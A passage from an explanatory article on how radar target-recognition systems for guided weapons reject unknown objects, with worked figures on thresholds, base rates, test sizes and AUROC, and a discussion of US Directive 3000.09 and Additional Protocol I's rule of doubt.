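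The withheld-class tests never changed the radar and the class together, as would happen if a weapon with a new sensor met an unlisted ship. *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition* (Yang and Zhao, 2025) comes closer to that situation. The survey also proposes a method of open-set domain adaptation, which adjusts a classifier to new conditions using unlabelled images taken under those conditions, some of which may show unknown classes. In experiments on the same two ship collections, the method rejected 80.3% of unknown ships, and its open-set accuracy was at least 3% better than that of seven other adaptation methods.

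It therefore accepted about one unknown ship in five. The 80.3% is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't give the share of known ships that the method kept. Adaptation also requires images from the new conditions in advance, and these are easier to collect for a satellite than for a single-use missile.

### The Air Force's "confidently wrong" algorithm

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) gives a military example of overconfidence after such a change. It quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, on a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense*, a page of news items dated 13 December 2021, lists the story and credits it to Defense One.

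By Simpson's account, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then switched to a sensor pointed almost straight down, and the program had to find several missiles. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data. Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its accuracy. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

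The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although the article describes the change as a subtle tweak, so it is unclear which of these caused the failure. The article also omits the number of images in the test, the kind of program used and what counted as a right answer, and it cites no published data.

The best-known number is ambiguous. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". This could mean that its average confidence was 0.9, in which case its expected calibration error was at least 0.65, or that it gave high confidence to 90% of its answers. The story is consistent with the published radar results, but it is an official's recollection of one test, so it can't show how often such failures occur. Later retellings can make it sound more conclusive, as when Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25%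 "in real conditions", a detail that isn't in Defense One's article.

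## Choosing the threshold and acting on a rejection

Designers must set a threshold for most rejection methods before a weapon can use them, and they must also decide what the weapon does when it rejects an object.

### Setting the threshold from known vehicles

Engineers with no examples of unknown objects can still choose what share of known vehicles to keep. They hold some images of known vehicles out of training, run them through the network, and sort the scores. With 99 such images, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score should reject 5% of new images of known vehicles, by the same counting argument that supports prediction sets.

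The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 images that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rejection rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 2% and 9%. With 999 images and a threshold at the fiftieth-lowest score, the range narrows to about 4–6%. Both ranges assume independent images taken under the conditions of use, so they would not hold for a tank seen from a much steeper angle.

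This procedure controls only the loss of targets, because images of known vehicles cannot reveal the false acceptance rate.

### Tuning with sample unknowns

With some sample unknowns, engineers can weigh the two kinds of error against each other. If π is the share of objects that are targets, the average cost per object at threshold τ is

cost(τ) = *c*₁ × π × (share of targets rejected) + *c*₂ × (1 − π) × (share of other objects accepted),

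where *c*₁ is the cost of missing a target and *c*₂ the cost of accepting something else. The next table applies this to the fifteen vehicles from the first worked example on thresholds. It gives both errors a cost of 1, so the last two columns simply count errors.

| Threshold | Targets rejected | Others accepted | Errors per 1,000 objects if 500 are targets | Errors per 1,000 objects if 20 are targets |
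|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 70% | 0% | 350 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| 0.71 | 10% | 40% | 250 | 394 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 60% | 300 | 588 |

The best threshold is 0.80 when half the objects are targets and 0.97 when only 20 in 1,000 are. At 0.97 the system misses 14 of the 20 targets, so it does only slightly better than never firing, which would make 20 errors. Counting a false attack as worse than a miss would favour strict thresholds even more. A threshold that maximises accuracy on a test with equal numbers of known and unknown vehicles is therefore likely to be much too low where targets are rare.

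The sample unknowns may also differ from the ones the weapon encounters. Lee and Kim write that engineers generally tune the threshold on a few test samples, and that it becomes less accurate as new types of unknown target appear. Engineers cannot recalibrate it for each case on a battlefield, because nobody knows in advance which types will appear. A threshold left unchanged stopped working when Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown classes.

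### What "threshold-free" methods use instead

The threshold-free classifier from Li and colleagues (a different group from the critics of softmax scores) learns its "unknown" class from artificial radar images made by a GAN's generator. To keep the generator from producing the same image repeatedly, they have it make two images at a time for the same class label and penalise it if the two are too similar. Another loss term pulls the features of real vehicles towards a shared centre and keeps those of the artificial images further out.

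Rejecting an object whenever "unknown" scores highest still involves a threshold, fixed at zero, because the system rejects the object if the logit for "unknown" minus the highest logit for a known class is above zero. If the logits are 3.0 for the T-72 and 2.0 for "unknown", the system accepts the object, but it would reject the object if an engineer added 1.5 to every "unknown" logit. If the generator's images came to match real targets, labelling them "unknown" would teach the network to reject real targets.

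Li and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy for their method with seven MSTAR vehicles known and the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 withheld, compared with 86.3% for the category-aware binary checks and 69.6% for OpenMax. On the SAMPLE data, their method reached 95.6%, against 91.3% and 80.8%. Xiao and colleagues had measured 73.7% for OpenMax with the same vehicles withheld, so part of the difference between methods may depend on how carefully each group set up its baselines.

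The paper does not report a false acceptance rate. If accuracy is the share of correct answers, the system made about 202 errors on MSTAR, so it could have accepted anywhere from none to 34% of the 587 images of unknown vehicles as known.

### When targets are rare

Suppose a munition searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. Its system accepts 95% of targets and 10% of everything else.

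| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Rejected | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Present | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 117 accepted objects, or 16%, are targets. The system is 9.5 times as likely to accept a target as a non-target, but non-targets outnumber targets 49 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a threshold-free network. Suppose half its training images were artificial unknowns, and it gives an object a probability of 0.9 for "T-72" and 0.1 for "unknown", which is odds of 9 to 1. Even if those odds were accurate for the training mixture, they would fall to 9 to 49 in this area, a probability of about 16% that the object is a T-72.

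For 90% of the accepted objects to be targets, the classifier could accept only about two non-targets along with the 19 real targets. Two out of 980 non-targets is a false acceptance rate of about 0.2%, one fiftieth of the original rate. The required rate depends heavily on how common targets are, as the middle column of the next table shows.

| Targets per 1,000 objects | Highest false acceptance rate that keeps 90% of acceptances correct | Unknown test objects needed, with none accepted |
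|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6% | about 110 |
| 20 | 0.22% | about 1,400 |
| 5 | 0.05% | about 5,600 |

### How many unknown objects a test needs

The last column gives the number of unknown objects needed in a test to show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the requirement. If the true false acceptance rate is *q*, the system has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of rejecting all *n* independent unknown objects. The test needs enough objects to bring that chance down to 5% for a system that only just fails the requirement. For *q* = 0.00215, this takes 1,390 objects.

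The test often fails good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, less than half the limit, would reject all 1,390 objects only about a quarter of the time. Engineers can permit one acceptance if they test about 2,200 objects, or two if they test about 2,900.

Published tests rarely have that many images of unknown vehicles, and the images are far from independent. The next table shows the highest false acceptance rate consistent with each test, at 95% confidence, if the system had accepted none of these images. One column treats every image as independent, and the other assumes that the system accepts or rejects all images of a vehicle type together.

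| Test | Images of unknown vehicles | Unknown types | Limit if images are independent | Limit if only types are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SAMPLE | 165 | 3 | 1.8% | 63% |
| Li and colleagues, MSTAR | 587 | 3 | 0.5% | 63% |
| Gao and colleagues, MSTAR | 1,838 | 7 | 0.16% | 35% |

Only Gao and colleagues' test has enough images, and their system accepted 5.8% of the unknown vehicles, far more than 0.2%. But the 1,838 images show only seven individual vehicles, and neighbouring headings are a degree or two apart. If the network mistakes one view of a truck for a tank, it will probably make the same mistake on the next view.

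The correct value lies somewhere between those in the last two columns. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the number of independent observations by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 196 images per vehicle and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 587 MSTAR images are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Rejecting all 587 would show that the false acceptance rate was below roughly 10%.

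More images of the same vehicles would help very little. A convincing test needs many different vehicles on different ground, chosen to represent what the weapon will encounter. Even then, the 95% confidence applies only to the mixture of objects the engineers sampled from. If they tested mainly on rocks and sheds, they would learn little about how the classifier handles buses.

### What AUROC hides

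AUROC barely reflects performance at false acceptance rates at or below 0.2%. That region covers only 0.2% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so performance there can change the area under the curve by at most 0.002.

Two invented systems show the consequence.

- In system A, 2% of unknown objects score above every target, and the rest score below every target.
- In system B, 2% of targets score below every unknown object, and the rest score above every unknown object.

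Both systems have an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a target scores higher than an unknown object in 98% of pairs. System B can accept 98% of targets without accepting any unknown objects. To accept any targets at all, System A must also accept 2% of unknown objects, nearly ten times the limit in the example.

Real scores are less extreme. If the scores of targets and other objects followed bell curves of equal width, the system that accepts 95% of targets and 10% of other objects would have an AUROC of about 0.98, which would be a very good result in most of the radar tests. Raising the threshold until 90% of accepted objects were targets would reduce the share of targets accepted to about 43%. Keeping 95% of targets at a false acceptance rate of 0.2% would require an AUROC of about 0.999. These figures rely on the far tails of the bell curves, where a few lookalike vehicles could easily make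 the real false acceptance rate much worse.

### What a weapon can do with "unknown"

The simplest response to a rejection is to hold fire and keep searching. In the example, the system then fails to engage one target in 20 at the original threshold and 11 or 12 in 20 at the strict one. That may be acceptable for an attacking munition, but a defensive system that holds fire on a real missile puts its own crew at risk, as in the Patriot case.

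A second look takes time, and using it carelessly can make matters worse. If the weapon looks again at each object it has rejected and fires when the second look passes, every non-target gets two chances to be accepted. The table compares this rule with other ways of using two looks. The rows that average scores again assume bell curves.

| Rule | Targets accepted | Other objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
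| One look | 95% | 10% |
| Accept if either look passes | 99.75% | 19% |
| Accept only if both looks pass | 90% | 1% |
| Average the two scores, independent errors | 95% | 0.6% |
| Average the two scores, errors with a correlation of 0.8 | 95% | 7.5% |

The second to fourth rows assume that the errors in the two looks are independent. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart show almost the same view, so their results would probably be closer to the last row. A look from another side should help more, but the munition needs the fuel and time to get there.

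A second sensor can reject some objects that the first wrongly accepts, but as with tests in series, the errors of the two may be correlated. It adds weight and cost, and a learned recogniser would also need a second set of training images covering every vehicle in the library.

Asking an operator requires a working radio link and enough time for an answer. The benefit also depends on which objects the system refers to the operator. In the example, an operator who spent 30 seconds on each of the 883 rejected objects would take more than seven hours and find one target. Checking the 117 accepted objects at the same rate would take about an hour and could prevent 98 false attacks. A system that consults the operator only when the network answers "unknown" would refer none of those 98.

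One compromise is to use two thresholds. The weapon acts alone on objects that score above the higher threshold, refers those between the two to the operator, and ignores the rest. With the bell curves above, it would act alone on about ten objects, nine of them targets, and refer about 107, ten of them targets.

Operators make mistakes too. If an operator approved 95% of the targets among the 117 accepted objects and 10% of the non-targets, only about 65% of the approved objects would be targets, even if the operator's errors were independent of the network's. An operator who sees only the same blurred image as the network is likely to share some of its errors.

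Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives examples of weapons that differ in the operator's role. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack. The Russian V2U, a munition that loiters over an area before attacking, can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets without an operator. A munition without radio contact cannot refer an uncertain object to an operator, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does with one.

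US doctrine may be moving towards less operator involvement. Targeting principles revised in April 2026 envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the operator only monitors, a mistaken acceptance leads to an attack unless the operator notices it in time, whereas a system that needs approval does not attack until the operator gives it.

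A single-use munition that runs out of height or fuel can self-destruct, as the sensor-fuzed submunitions do. The munition is then lost without attacking any target it failed to recognise. The explosion can also injure people below, and a self-destruct device that fails leaves a live warhead on the ground.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the department had amended in 2017.

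The 2023 directive requires enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Either withholding fire or asking an operator would satisfy this rule.

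The rule does not mention unknown objects or recognition scores. An uncertain identification could count as a failure to stay within the constraints, for example if the commander had authorised attacks only on tanks. But the system would have to detect the uncertainty first, so a network that confidently labels a bus as a tank would not trigger a stop.

The policy section also does not set an acceptable false acceptance rate. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what they approved. Adding a vehicle to the library or moving to new terrain could therefore require a new review.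 Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review.

The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

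Outsiders can do little to check how the directive works in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon. Just Security's account of the V2U does not cover how often the system rejects objects that are not targets.

A threshold also needs checking after a weapon enters service, because the mixture of objects it encounters may change. The directive calls for monitoring to identify when a new environment requires more testing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone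 would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so their monitoring plans may not have been settled.

### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

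An "unknown" result does not by itself settle how Article 52 applies, because the object might be a bus, which is normally civilian, or an armoured vehicle missing from the library, which is not. Article 57 is broader and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An attacker who fires on an unidentified vehicle with no other information would struggle to meet that duty.

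These duties fall on people, and the treaty sets no numerical level of doubt. A softmax probability of 0.99 does not remove the doubt, because it is calculated as if the object were in the library. If planners expect only 16% of accepted objects in an area to be targets, they know before launching the weapon that they have good reason to doubt every acceptance there.
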